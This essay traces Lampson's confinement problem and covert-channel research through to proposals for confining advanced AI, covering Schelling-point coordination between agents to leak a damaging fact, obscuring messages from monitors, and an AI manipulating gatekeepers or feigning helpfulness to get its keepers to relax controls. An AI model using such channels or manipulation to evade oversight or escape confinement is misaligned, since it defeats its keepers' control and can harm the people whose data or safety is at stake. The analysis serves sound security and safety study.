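# Lampson's confinement problem and the confinement of advanced AI

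## Lampson's 1973 problem and his rules for confining a program

The confinement problem is how to run an untrusted program on secret data so that the program can pass the data only to the person who called it. The computer scientist Butler Lampson named the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), a three-page paper that also proposed a short list of rules for solving it. From 2012, writers on AI safety took up the problem for another kind of untrusted program, an advanced AI system whose keepers want it to affect the outside world only in ways they authorise.

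### The customer, the service and its owner

Lampson had time-shared machines in mind. A large computer of around 1970 served many people at once, each at a terminal, by working on one person's program for a moment and then on the next person's. The supervisor is the part of the operating system that runs the programs and shares the machine among them. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a long tutorial on the security of such machines, describes time-sharing as one computer simulating several, each with no sign of the others "except that each runs more slowly than usual".

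Lampson's problem involves a customer, a service and an owner. The customer has data to process, the service is the program that processes it, and the owner wrote the service and may want the data for himself. If a firm runs its payroll through a tax program written by an outsider, the firm is the customer, the program is the service, and the outsider is the owner. The firm may not be able to check the program by reading its code, because the program may be proprietary or hold private data of its own. Lampson grants that the service also needs protection from the customer, but he does not address that problem.

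Even on a system that stops every unauthorised access, Lampson sees two ways in which the service can injure the customer. It may not do what the owner advertised, or it may leak the customer's input to the owner. He knows no general technical remedy for bad output short of certifying the program, but a customer can use wrong answers as evidence to claim compensation. A leak usually leaves him with no evidence, because the payroll can be correct and the original file intact even though the data has been copied. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, which cannot stop a thief but forces him to damage the cabinet, so that the next user discovers the loss. They say that designers of computer systems rarely rely on this sort of protection, since a clever attacker can undo both the damage and the stored records of it.

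Computer systems ordinarily keep files private through access control. Each time a program tries to open a file, the system checks whether that program, or the person it runs for, has permission. This does not help against the tax program, which needs permission to read the data in order to compute the tax. Saltzer and Schroeder note in a footnote that nothing prevents an authorised program from copying what it reads to a place where other people may read it. They compare this to a taxpayer who shows his income to an adviser and wants to stop the adviser from passing it to a firm that prepares mailing lists. They report that in 1975 few computer systems kept any such control over data after releasing it, and that the mechanisms in those few were incomplete.

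Lampson wants to be able to confine any program, including one that its owner wrote to steal data. He does not require every program that works unconfined to work under confinement. He accepts that a program may be halted if it tries to escape, as long as it leaks nothing.

### Seven leaks

To show how much access control misses, Lampson lists ways a service could get data to its owner. He numbers them from 0 and credits the last two to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories.

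0. The service has memory of its own. It collects data, waits until its owner calls it, and returns the data to him.
1. The service writes the data into a permanent file in its owner's directory, where he picks it up at leisure.
2. The service creates a temporary file and gives its owner access. Programs need temporary files for honest work, so a ban would be unreasonable. The owner checks at intervals whether the file exists and reads it before the service finishes and the file disappears.
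3. The service sends a message to a program under its owner's control, through the system's own facility for messages between programs.
4. The service encodes data in the bill for its work, of which the owner must get a copy.
5. The service encodes data in the locks that stop one program from reading a file while another writes it.
6. The service encodes data in its effect on the speed of the machine.

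Numbers 1 to 3 are the leaks a careful administrator would think of. The bill is harder because the service is supposed to produce it. Suppose a plausible charge for the payroll run is anywhere from $50.00 to $59.99, a range of 1,000 possible amounts in whole cents. The owner wrote the program, so he can make it take a number from 0 to 999 from the secret data and charge that many cents above $50. A bill for $57.31 then means 731, which might be the director's salary in hundreds of dollars. Each bill carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits, enough to answer about ten yes-or-no questions about the data. A firm that runs its payroll monthly leaks another 10 bits or so each time, through bills that look ordinary.

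Rounding the charge to whole dollars would leave ten possible amounts, which can carry 3.3 bits. Lampson estimates that suitably restricting the form of bills reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it takes "more far-reaching measures". He also notes that if the owner pays for the computing resources the service uses, the service can encode data in the amount it consumes. Making the customer pay for those resources prevents this.

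A program can also leak data through file locks. Many systems prevent one program from opening a file for writing while another has it open for reading, because the reader could otherwise get a half-changed file. A failed attempt to open a file therefore shows that another program has it open, so an open file can stand for 1 and a closed file for 0. One program sets the value by keeping the file open for 1 or closing it for 0. The other reads the value by trying to open the file. Failure means 1, and success means 0, in which case it closes the file again at once.

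Lampson uses three files, which he names data, sendclock and receiveclock. One file is not enough, because the receiver needs a signal that a new bit is ready and the sender needs a signal that the receiver has taken it. All three files start closed, and one bit passes as follows.

1. The service opens the data file if the bit is 1 and leaves it closed if the bit is 0. It then opens sendclock, which means that a bit is ready.
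2. The owner's program, which has been testing sendclock over and over, finds it open. It tests the data file, records the bit, and opens receiveclock to acknowledge it.
3. The service finds receiveclock open and closes sendclock.
4. The owner's program finds sendclock closed and closes receiveclock.
5. The service finds receiveclock closed, and everything is ready for the next bit.

The service needs only permission to read some files that its owner can write, which looks harmless. The files can be empty. Repeating the five steps sends a stream of any length, and no step breaks an access rule.

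In the last leak, the service varies how much it computes against how much it reads and writes, or how often it makes the supervisor move blocks of memory to and from the disk (paging). This slightly speeds up or slows down everyone else's programs, and the owner's program times itself to detect the change. The two programs need not share a file. Other users' work disturbs the signal, so the channel is noisy. Lampson points out that information theory supplies codes that can get a message through a noisy channel reliably, as long as the service has some effect on the system, however small. Noise lowers the channel capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. If the owner's program could tell a 1 from a 0 only 55 per cent of the time, with errors equally likely both ways, the standard formula gives a capacity of about 0.007 bits per attempt, or some 620 bits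 a day at one attempt a second.

### From memorylessness to masking

Lampson presents his rules in sequence, and most of the later ones repair a fault in what came before. He starts by requiring a confined program to be memoryless, meaning that it must not preserve information within itself from one call to the next. This removes leak 0, and he thinks it is easy to enforce on most systems of the time. In the programming language ALGOL, for instance, a procedure is memoryless if it has no variables that outlast a call and refers to none outside itself.

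Lampson's next rule is **total isolation**, under which a confined program makes no calls on any other program. A call is any transfer of control that the confined program causes. The rule is sufficient, but Lampson calls it "quite impractical" because it rules out calls to the supervisor. The file-lock example shows that even a request to open a file can leak information, so total isolation has to forbid such requests. The system-load example shows that implicit calls to the supervisor can leak information too, and these occur during input and output, paging and the division of time among programs. A program that avoided all of these could hardly do useful work on a shared machine.

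Confinement is a condition under which a program runs, not a fixed property of the program. A confined program can therefore call a second program without leaking data if the system confines that one too. The chain of calls ends at the supervisor, which nobody can confine. Lampson answers that the customer might trust it, meaning that he believes the supervisor will not leak his data or help a confined program to do so. The resulting rule, **transitivity**, is that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too.

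Transitivity moves the whole burden onto the supervisor, which must now guard against every possible leak. Lampson sorts the channels that it has to guard into three kinds. Storage channels are places that the service can write and an unconfined program can read, at once or later. He puts the file locks here, along with everything else on his list except the bill and the system load. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is meant to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels are those "not intended for information transfer at all", and his example is the load on the system. (Later writers use the term more widely and count many storage channels as covert.)

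Lampson thinks fairly straightforward techniques can stop leaks through storage. The supervisor can defeat the file-lock leak by making a copy when somebody wants to write a file that a confined program is reading. The confined program keeps reading the copy, and the writer proceeds with no sign that anyone had the file open. The owner's program now always succeeds in opening the file, so the owner learns nothing from its attempts.

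For the other two kinds, Lampson has one principle, **masking**: the caller determines everything that a confined program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. Applied to the bill, this seems to let customers set their own prices. Lampson admits that this looks absurd at first, but he argues that industry already buys things this way. The vendor publishes specifications from which a customer can work out the price, the customer sends a purchase order stating it, and the vendor may turn the order down. A trusted intermediary could do the calculation automatically. The amount then depends only on the published terms and the customer's order, so the service cannot hide a message in it. The service must also accept or refuse on the terms alone, a condition Lampson leaves unstated. If it could look at the data before refusing, and its owner heard of the refusal, the refusal would itself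 leak one bit of information.

A customer can dictate the contents of a bill but can't directly control how a program affects the speed of the machine, so covert channels need one more rule, **enforcement**. The supervisor must make sure that what the program puts into these channels matches the caller's specification. If the customer has specified a steady load for ten minutes, the supervisor may have to slow the program down or generate pointless disk traffic. Lampson calls this "conceptually straightforward" but concedes that it may cost a lot. In this example, a job that needs two minutes must look as if it took ten.

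For customers who will not pay that much, he offers a cheaper option, which is to accept some leakage but limit the capacity of the covert channels. How well this protects a secret depends on its size. At one bit a minute, a payroll file of a million bits would take nearly two years to leak, while a seven-letter password, at eight bits a letter, would take less than an hour.

### Whether a trustworthy supervisor is possible

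The rules after transitivity all depend on a supervisor that deserves the customer's trust. Lampson says such a supervisor is hard to write, and he uses the rest of his note to argue that it is possible. His method is to list all the channels and then block each one. He says the number of channels is "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite".

Knowing that the number of channels is finite does not help a designer who cannot tell when he has found them all, and Lampson concedes that there "is not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. He still treats his examples as a complete enumeration because he chose them to cover every possibility he had been able to think of. He reasonably calls the result a "plausibility argument", since it supports only the claim that masking and enforcement will close the channels if the designers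 know all of them. He gives no method for finding them all. The abstract promises necessary conditions and the text describes several of the rules as sufficient, but he proves neither.

The gap is widest at the storage channels. Lampson says the main difficulty there is identifying all the kinds of storage that a supervisor maintains. File locks are an example of this difficulty, because nobody designing a lock thinks of it as a place to write data. He then says he will not consider this class of channels further. So where his case most needs an argument, he gives only one worked example, the copied file, which closes one channel that was already known.

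Lampson does not seem to have thought later that the field had closed the gap. *Perspectives on Security* (Lampson, 2015), an overview of fifty years of the subject, described the main themes as isolating a computation from its environment and then enabling exactly the communication that a security policy allows, which is close to his 1973 programme. His slides for the talk still listed making something complex secure among the things "we don't know how to do". He also noted that access control had prevailed over control of information flow in deployed systems.

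### Borrowed programs and Trojan horses

Two years after Lampson's note, Saltzer and Schroeder included confinement in their general account of protection. Their glossary defines it as letting somebody else's program work on one's data while ensuring that the program "cannot release the information". They distinguish confinement from complete isolation, in which no information or control flows between users. Complete isolation is easier to build but useless to a customer who wants somebody else's program to work on his data.

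The borrowed programs in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* are everyday ones, such as a fast sorting program from a contract software house. Unless the borrower audits the whole program, he cannot be sure that it does not make an illicit copy of the data it sorts. He could refuse to run anything written elsewhere, but the paper says that for most organisations this would be "an unbearable economic burden". A footnote distinguishes two dangers. A borrowed program may reach data that it should not access, and the defence is encapsulation, which limits what it can reach. It may also release data that it legitimately needs, and the defence is confinement. People often combine the two threats under the name "Trojan Horse", which the footnote credits to D. Edwards.

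The confinement machinery they describe is stricter than ordinary access control in two respects. First, the borrowed program cannot decide who may read the files it creates, so it cannot make a copy and then open the copy to its author. Second, the system labels data by compartment and restricts where the program may write. For example, a program might read pricing data for a new product, labelled both "pricing policy" and "new product line". If it could write to a file labelled only "pricing policy", people with no clearance for the new product could read the result. Their rule is that a confined program may write only to objects whose compartments are exactly its own. These labels apply to files, so they systematically address the plainest of Lampson's storage channels, but not signals sent through the load on the machine.

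Several of the eight design principles in the same paper bear on the remaining problem. The most directly relevant is least common mechanism, which means minimizing the machinery that users share, because every shared mechanism is a potential information path between them. Given the choice, a designer should supply a new function as a library routine that each user runs as his own, rather than put it in the supervisor. This makes Lampson's enumeration problem easier, since a supervisor that does less has fewer channels to find. Economy of mechanism, which means keeping the design small and simple, helps with the search. Flaws that open an unwanted path do not show up in normal use, so someone has to inspect the software line by line, which is feasible only if the software is small enough. Least privilege, which gives each program only the access its job requires, limits how much a Trojan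 horse can steal but cannot protect the data that the job does require.

Saltzer and Schroeder say that no one knows how to build a system without flaws, and they offer these principles as warnings. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it means showing that the designers anticipated every possible threat. Lampson ran into a specific case of this difficulty with channels. They also report that in penetration exercises on many different general-purpose systems, users could in every case construct programs that obtained information without authorisation. Most operating systems of 1975 ran an "unreasonably large" amount of system software with no protection constraints on it, and a customer following the rule of transitivity would have to trust all of it. Users who really needed security resorted to brute-force measures, such as giving the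 whole machine to one task at a time.

They are more pessimistic than Lampson about confinement itself, and call complete confinement of a program on a shared system "very difficult, or perhaps impossible". They cite the variable paging rate, and Edwards's phrase for signals of this sort, "banging on the walls". They also give an example that is not on Lampson's list, in which the program simply stops. The customer goes back to the program's author for help, and the author thereby learns that it stopped. If the program was written to stop only when the payroll contains a certain name, the author now knows that the name is there. A supervisor can't mask this signal, because the customer delivers it himself, outside the machine. He can keep the secret by not asking for help, but then he has to do without the program.

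## Covert channels and the limits of restricting them

Lampson did not count file locks as covert channels, but engineers who later tried to build confinement into real systems did. Leaking payroll data through a file lock does as much damage as leaking it by varying the machine's load.

### What counts as a covert channel

*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) advised companies that wanted the US government to rate their systems as secure. It lists five definitions of "covert channel" from 1973 to 1990, starting with Lampson's. In 1977, Marvin Schaefer and colleagues widened the term to cover storage in "variables that describe resource states", such as whether a disk is full. File locks fit that definition and also Richard Kemmerer's from 1983, which includes anything "not normally viewed as data objects" that one party uses to pass information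 to another.

The most exact of the five, by C.-R. Tsai and colleagues, starts from a security policy that states who may communicate with whom. A possible communication between two programs is covert if and only if the policy forbids communication between the parties the programs represent. The same signal can therefore be covert under one policy and legal under another. If a policy completely separates two departments, any signal between them is covert, but a military policy may allow signals from an unclassified program to a secret one and forbid only the reverse.

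The system must also enforce the policy regardless of what its users want. If users can set permissions on their own files, a Trojan horse running on a user's behalf can give its author access to them, so Gligor thinks it pointless to ask what else it might leak covertly. He adds that covert channels can also carry information into a program. In his example, an accounts program that prints cheques contains a Trojan horse. A user whom the policy bars from influencing the program controls who gets paid by sending covert signals to the Trojan horse.

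A covert channel requires a sender that cooperates with the receiver, whereas a side channel leaks information unintentionally. For example, an encryption program may run slightly longer with some keys than with others, and a spy who times it may be able to work out the key. The same physical effect can serve as either kind of channel, but a cooperating sender can repeat its message and encode it against errors, while a spy using a side channel is limited to what the program happens to leak.

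Hiding a message in permitted output is different because the two parties are allowed to communicate and only the content is restricted. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* (1999), calls this information hiding and includes Lampson's legitimate channels, such as the bill, in this category. His standard example is a picture in which the sender replaces the two lowest-order bits of every pixel with a secret message, a change too small to notice.

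### Storage, timing and the disk arm

The US Department of Defense's 1985 *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* divided covert channels into two kinds. In a storage channel, one program directly or indirectly writes to a storage location and another reads it. In a timing channel, one program varies its use of the system's resources so that another can detect the change in response time.

Gligor gives an example of a storage channel in UNIX, where a directory that contains files can't be deleted. Suppose a secret program controls the contents of a directory that an unclassified program may try to delete. The secret program puts a file there to send a 1 and empties the directory to send a 0. The unclassified program then tries to delete the directory, and reads a 1 if the deletion fails and a 0 if it succeeds. Closing this channel would mean changing how UNIX deletes directories, and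 existing programs may rely on that behaviour.

Two programs that take turns on one processor can form a timing channel. The sender uses either a short or a long part of its turn, and the receiver measures how long it waits. The receiver has to detect this signal as it happens, whereas a signal sent by filling a directory lasts until somebody empties it.

The disk-arm channel does not fit this division. *Covert Channels*, a set of 2025 course slides from the University of California, Davis, describes a version in which two programs share a disk whose arm moves across numbered cylinders. The disk serves every request in the arm's current direction before reversing it. The receiver first reads cylinder 150, which leaves the arm there. To send a 1, the sender reads cylinder 140, which moves the arm down, and to send a 0 it reads 162, which moves the arm up. The receiver then requests cylinders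 139 and 161 together. The data from 139 arrives first if the sender sent a 1, and the data from 161 arrives first if it sent a 0.

The receiver needs only the order of the two replies, not a clock, so on the usual definition this is a storage channel, with the arm's position as the stored value. But if the receiver timed the request for cylinder 139 instead, the same arm movements would make a timing channel. The slides deal with this by counting any channel that depends on the order of events as a timing channel. Wray (1992) questioned the division and proposed a model that allows channels with features of both kinds. Gligor says there is no fundamental theoretical distinction and that he keeps the two terms only to match the official criteria.

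The distinction still matters to a defender who hopes to stop timing channels by removing accurate clocks, because the disk arm would continue to leak information. Gligor's remedy withholds all of a program's replies until the disk has cleared its queue, but this leaves the disk underused.

### Searching for channels

Lampson's plan depended on listing every channel, but he gave no method for doing so. Kemmerer supplied one in 1983, the shared resource matrix. An engineer makes a table with a row for each attribute of each shared resource, such as whether a file is open, and a column for each operation a program can request. He marks which operations change the attribute and which reveal it. He also marks indirect effects, since an operation that copies one attribute into another lets anyone who reads the copy learn about the original. A row with both kinds of mark is a candidate channel.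 In Lampson's file-lock example, opening a file changes the lock and a failed attempt to open it reveals the lock, so the lock's row would have had both marks. The engineer then checks by hand whether two programs that are forbidden to communicate could do so through the candidate channel.

Proofs about access rules do not replace this search. Millen had just proved that an experimental secure system satisfied the standard model of access control, he recalls, when its designer explained how a program could signal by using up the disk quota. The proof was correct, but the model did not cover quotas.

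The matrix helps much less with timing channels. Wray argued in 1992 that his model and Kemmerer's matrix could together construct every channel in a computer system. But Gligor wrote a year later that no accepted method existed for finding all timing channels, and that the matrix was no better for this than examining each system call ad hoc. The automatic tools of the time worked from formal specifications, which did not include how long an operation takes.

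### The cost of closing timing channels

In *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, Lipner (1975) proposed addressing storage channels by proving that the operating system prevents a borrowed program from writing anything in violation of a formal security policy. He thought designers could close Lampson's storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the channels that depend on time would reduce performance unreasonably.

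His scheme for these was a virtual clock, which advances only while the program itself is running. If the program waits three seconds while another uses the processor, its clock stops and it cannot measure the wait. Gligor objects that many system functions need real, continuous time and might stop working. He adds that programs can build their own clocks, for instance by having one program steadily increase a counter in shared memory while another reads it. Browser makers had the same problem decades later, when they made the clocks available to web pages less precise and researchers built their own to get around the change.

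A designer can instead stop programs from affecting each other's speed, but this wastes capacity. According to Multicians, a website about the Multics time-sharing system, closing one channel that worked through demand for the processor would have required the scheduler to reserve time slots for the more secret programs and leave the processor idle in any slot they did not use. For machines with several processors, Gligor suggests running programs at the same time only if they have the same secrecy level. If every waiting program has a different level, all but one of the processors sit idle.

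Norman Proctor and Peter Neumann concluded in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (1992) that systems whose processors serve several levels of secrecy seem "inherently either impractical or unsecure". They wanted to give each level its own processors and share only disks and network connections, so that the system would have no covert channels. Millen says nobody built such a system, and he suspects that sponsors preferred to keep believing it was impossible.

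Adding noise slows the system less. "Fuzzy time", which W.-M. Hu introduced in 1991, randomises the relation between real time and the time that programs can measure. Gligor reports that it slowed a VAX computer by only 5 to 6 per cent. He also reports that running extra programs to disturb the signal can remove up to about 75 per cent of a typical channel's bandwidth, though these programs also slow the system for other users. Both methods slow a leak but do not close the channel.

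Researchers keep finding timing channels in ordinary functions. *Sync+Sync* (USENIX Security, 2024) described one in the call that forces a file onto permanent storage. The call takes much longer when another program makes the same call, even if the two programs share no data. In 2025 the Davis slides still gave the goal as eliminating a channel if possible and otherwise minimizing its bandwidth, which is close to Lampson's 1973 advice.

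### How slow a leak has to be

If some channels must stay open, somebody has to decide what rate of leakage is tolerable. The 1985 criteria set three thresholds for this rate in a section headed *A Guideline on Covert Channels*.

- Above 100 bits a second, a channel counts as "high" bandwidth. Many terminals ran at about that rate, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if data could leak as fast as a common device printed it.
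- Below 1 bit a second, a channel is acceptable in most applications.
- Above 1 bit in 10 seconds, the system should be able to record the channel's use wherever possible.

Gligor uses a standard method to calculate the capacity of two channels in Secure Xenix, a version of UNIX, on an IBM PS/2. The directory channel described above carries about 0.5 bits a second. A second channel, which works by filling the system's table of files in use, carries about 48 bits a second. By the 1985 thresholds, the directory channel is acceptable but needs auditing, and the file-table channel is too fast to be acceptable in most applications.

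By 1999, Millen doubted that these numbers still made sense. The terminals were teletypes, which had nearly disappeared, while channels through shared hardware could carry thousands of bits a second and were almost unavoidable. He also pointed out that a user's most valuable information is probably a 512-bit encryption key. At the "acceptable" limit of 1 bit a second, the key would leak in under nine minutes.

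Noise does not remove this problem. Take again a made-up channel on which 45 per cent of the bits arrive flipped, each independently of the others. The standard formula for its capacity, in bits per use, is

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

and p is the chance of a flip. H(p), the entropy, measures how much uncertainty the flips create about each bit. It is 0 when bits never flip and 1 when they flip half the time. For p = 0.45, H(p) is about 0.9928 and C about 0.0072. At ten uses a second the channel carries 0.072 bits a second, and a 256-bit key gets out in about an hour.

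Reaching that speed takes an efficient code, but a crude code also works. The sender can transmit each bit of the key 1,000 times and the receiver can take the majority, which will be wrong for fewer than one bit in a thousand. Sending the key this way takes about seven hours. More noise helps the defender a great deal, because near p = 0.5 the capacity falls with the square of the gap between p and 0.5. Raising the share of flipped bits from 45 to 49 per cent cuts the capacity about 25-fold, so sending the key takes at least a day. The key can still get through eventually unless p is exactly 0.5, which is Lampson's point about noisy channels.

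A rate of 0.072 bits a second is below even the 1985 threshold for auditing. An evaluator would accept that figure only if the noise came from the system itself. Gligor rightly requires estimates of maximum bandwidth to assume that no other users are present, because an attacker can wait until no one else is using the system.

### Strategic confinement

All these limits are expressed in bits, which is a sensible measure of danger if a small leak does little harm. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that this assumption fails when the sender and receiver can choose what to leak.

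Schroeder de Witt starts with a customer who cannot use Lampson's masking because the billing routine sits inside a proprietary program that she can neither run nor certify. She can check only that the bill looks roughly plausible. She is still guaranteed that the owner learns at most the channel's capacity multiplied by the number of messages. Schroeder de Witt accepts this bound but denies that it limits the harm to her if three premises hold.

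1. The service and the owner's program are strategic. The service can reason about what to put in the bill, and the owner's program can reason about what the bill means.
2. They share enough knowledge of the world to settle on the same fact without discussing it. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point: each party picks it because it stands out and each expects the other to see that. Two people who lose each other in a shop may both go to the main entrance.
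3. The data contains a fact that is very damaging to reveal but takes few bits to state, such as whether somebody has a particular diagnosis.

Suppose a politician's medical record is a million bits long and the channel can leak one bit. An arbitrary bit of the record is almost worthless to the service's owner. But if both programs recognise that the most damaging question is whether the politician has dementia, the service can answer it by billing an odd or even number of cents. Because both programs arrive at the question independently, the channel only has to carry the answer.

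Schroeder de Witt agrees that this can be described as data compression with a codebook that the two sides happen to share, but says the danger lies in what the sender chooses to preserve.

He is less convincing when he says that an ordinary program has no reason to prefer a damaging fact to an arbitrary fragment. Lampson wanted to confine programs whose owners had written them to steal, and such an owner can pick the damaging fact in advance. For example, Saltzer and Schroeder's program that stops only when a certain name is in the payroll leaks one well-chosen bit. Strategic programs differ because nobody has to plan the theft. The programs could find the damaging fact in data that no human attacker has seen, and agree on it without prior arrangement.

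This is difficult because the two models have to agree on the question, on where in the bill to look for the answer, and on whether odd means yes. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models reliably make the same choice in coordination games, which makes the second premise plausible. He also cites preliminary work suggesting that success depends on shared material, repeated interaction and common knowledge. None of this work shows two models picking out the most harmful fact in a confidential record and passing it on.

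He expects the problem to arise in systems of learnt agents, meaning programs that get their behaviour from training, as language models do. Nobody can write a complete specification of what such a program does, so nobody can certify that it leaves every channel unused. Training can also settle on any of many equally good conventions, and an outsider who cannot rerun the training generally cannot predict which. He concludes that complete removal of covert channels is unavailable in practice for sufficiently capable agents. That leaves Lampson's fallback of reducing capacity, which still limits harm if at least one of three conditions holds:

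- the sender is not strategic;
- the two sides lack the shared knowledge to single out a harmful fact;
- the remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

Ordinary capacity limits often meet the last condition when the harm depends on leaking many bits, as when a thief needs the whole payroll. The condition is far harder to meet for a single yes-or-no fact, and meeting it may not be enough to protect that fact. If the owner thinks a diagnosis is as likely as not, its entropy is 1 bit. A channel limited to half a bit meets the condition, but it could still let the owner guess correctly 89 per cent of the time. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt gives a stricter and better standard, that the channel must carry almost no information about the fact.

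Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that others have already measured leaks by harm instead of bits. Researchers in quantitative information flow score a leak by its value to an attacker, and some of them model attackers who adapt or play a game against the defender. He claims as new only that strategic agents may themselves select whichever fact does the most damage, whereas in the earlier work the person building the model specifies what the attacker values. A customer could still use the earlier methods if she could list the damaging facts in her own data, but that list may be as hard to complete as Lampson's list of channels.

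Schroeder de Witt argues that greater capability helps the defender and the agents in different ways, in reply to the objection that it helps both equally. The defender gets better at restricting information, because a better monitor can interpret messages more accurately, test a system more thoroughly and find more channels. But the agents can obscure their messages to defeat interpretation, and authenticate them to each other so that an overseer can no longer test the agents by posing as a partner. They also get better at doing harm with a little information, so if the overseer cuts the channel's capacity, they can use what remains to send the most harmful fact.

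This reply shows that better monitoring need not restore the link between bits and harm, but not that the agents will outpace the defenders. A defender who finds and closes more channels may get the remaining capacity low enough to protect even a single fact, and Schroeder de Witt does not measure how fast either side improves. He also leaves open whether an overseer could detect a leak's effects in time to prevent the damage. Whichever side improves faster, he advises designers who cannot rule out a leak to limit the harm that the agents could do with it.

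## Two proposals of 2012 for confining an advanced AI

In Lampson's problem, a service steals its customer's data for the service's owner. People who confine an advanced AI also worry that the program may pursue aims nobody meant it to have, and that it may do so by influencing people, including its keepers, without leaking any data. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) considers the danger to developers who test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most kinds of mental work. Some natural goals would give such a system reasons to tamper with the test, copy itself onto the internet or talk its developers into doing something dangerous.

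This makes it hard to apply masking, Lampson's rule that the caller determines what a confined program puts out. A customer can work out what his bill should be, but someone who asks an AI which of two drugs will work can't work out the answer himself. The reply can inform him only to the extent that he couldn't have predicted it, and to that same extent the AI can choose what he reads. Keepers can still fix the length, format and timing of a reply, but fixing its content too would make the system useless to them. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, still lists masking among the minimum requirements for confining an AI.

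### Chalmers's leakproof singularity

The philosopher David Chalmers had faced the same conflict in 2010, while writing about the singularity, a runaway process in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one. He wanted people to check whether the resulting systems were benign before giving them access to the world. He suggested creating them inside a simulated world whose laws prevent anything done inside from causing a leak to the outside. He called this ideal a leakproof singularity.

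Chalmers himself judged it "impossible, or at least pointless", because an AI that has no effect on people is of no use to them, and merely watching the simulation lets information out. The observers can also release the AI, for instance by connecting it to the internet, and many of the benefits they hope for depend on their doing so. An AI that could talk to them might persuade them to release it by describing the diseases it would cure. Even without talking, an AI that knew enough about human psychology might behave in a way that made them let it out.

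Chalmers therefore wanted to stop information from leaking in as well. The keepers should not converse with the AI or give it human texts, and they should avoid quirks in the simulated world that might hint at who designed it. Lampson needed no such rule, because his service could know everything about the customer as long as it could not pass the knowledge on.

Chalmers expected that a system far beyond human ability would escape a virtual world if it wanted to. He still recommended virtual worlds for early systems, because they might let people observe an AI for a time while it had no control over the real world, and because he thought an AI with a physical body would almost certainly be more dangerous.

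### Yampolskiy's safe questions

In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned Chalmers's ideal into a version of Lampson's problem. He defines the AI confinement problem as that of restricting an AI to an environment from which it can't exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the authority in charge has authorised it. An AI that breaks this restriction has escaped.

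Under this definition, an AI can escape without its program leaving the machine. Yampolskiy's later essay *The AI containment problem* gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling the processor's cooling fan. But the definition doesn't cover manipulation through permitted answers. If an authorised answer persuades a gatekeeper (a person who talks to the AI and can release it) to do something disastrous, the AI has exchanged no unauthorised information, so it has not escaped.

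Yampolskiy's protocol deals with this danger by limiting what the keepers may ask. Open-ended questions give an AI room to manipulate whoever reads the answers, so he allows only "safe questions", which a person could answer without the AI's help, and restricts the possible answers. A group of experts could review each question beforehand.

In his example, a scientist has two potential cures for cancer that look equally promising, and each would take three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the AI which to try first. If exactly one cure works, these are the possible outcomes.

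- Good advice produces a cure in 3 years.
- A coin toss produces one in 3 or 6 years, or 4.5 on average.
- Hostile advice produces one in 6 years.

A hostile AI therefore delays the scientist by 1.5 years compared with a coin toss, and a helpful one saves 1.5 years. Yampolskiy compares consulting the AI to being a very lucky guesser in a multiple-choice test.

Taking the advice looks better still with more candidates. If there are ten cures and one works, testing them in random order takes 16.5 years on average, and good advice cuts this to 3. Hostile advice about which to test first raises it only to 18, because after the first failure the scientist tests the other nine in random order. The possible loss is still 1.5 years, while the possible gain has grown to 13.5.

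The cure question risks little because the scientist will test whatever the AI recommends, and because he would have been willing to choose by tossing a coin. A short answer is not enough to keep the loss small. Whether to give a new vaccine to everybody tomorrow without a trial is also a yes-or-no question, and a false yes could kill millions. Schroeder de Witt's warning that one leaked bit can do great harm applies equally to advice.

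Even the cure question can be unsafe if the scientist doesn't know enough about his options. The two cures look alike to him, but work on one of them might also lead to a dangerous virus. A hostile AI that foresaw the virus would choose that cure every time, whereas a coin toss would choose it half the time.

Yampolskiy adds technical safeguards. He wants unintelligent programs, with no power to release the AI, to carry out all supervision, maintenance and communication. Nobody can flatter or bribe such a program, but it may contain bugs that a capable AI might find. He also suggests homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data that stays encrypted. The AI would receive the important modules of its own program only in encrypted form, so that it could run but not study them. It is unclear why he would encrypt only the important modules. If the technique were fast and reliable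 enough for those, the keepers would have good reason to encrypt the whole program.

A more serious objection is that few useful questions qualify as safe. People want an advanced AI mainly for answers they could not find themselves, such as the design of a new cure, and the protocol forbids asking for them. It allows the AI to save people time on work they would have finished anyway.

Success would also tempt the AI's keepers to relax the rule. If the AI picked the better of two options ten times in a row, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand attempts, they would naturally want to ask how it knew. They might then ask an open-ended question, such as what else to try. A hostile AI could give good advice for years to bring this about, and nothing in the protocol prevents the keepers from relaxing it.

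Yampolskiy claims that his protocol is verifiably secure against leaks, even if the AI has read a full description of it. This claim is too strong, since each permitted answer still carries a bit that the AI chooses. He thinks long-term, secure confinement is unlikely to be possible, but hopes that the protocol will give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution.

### Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on Oracle AI

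Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, asked whether people could safely use an Oracle AI, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They were concerned with superhuman systems, which reach their goals better than people do in nearly every field. They examined three kinds of methods. Capability control limits what the Oracle can do or find out, motivational control tries to give it safe aims, and checks and balances use other systems or people to catch its mistakes and deceptions.

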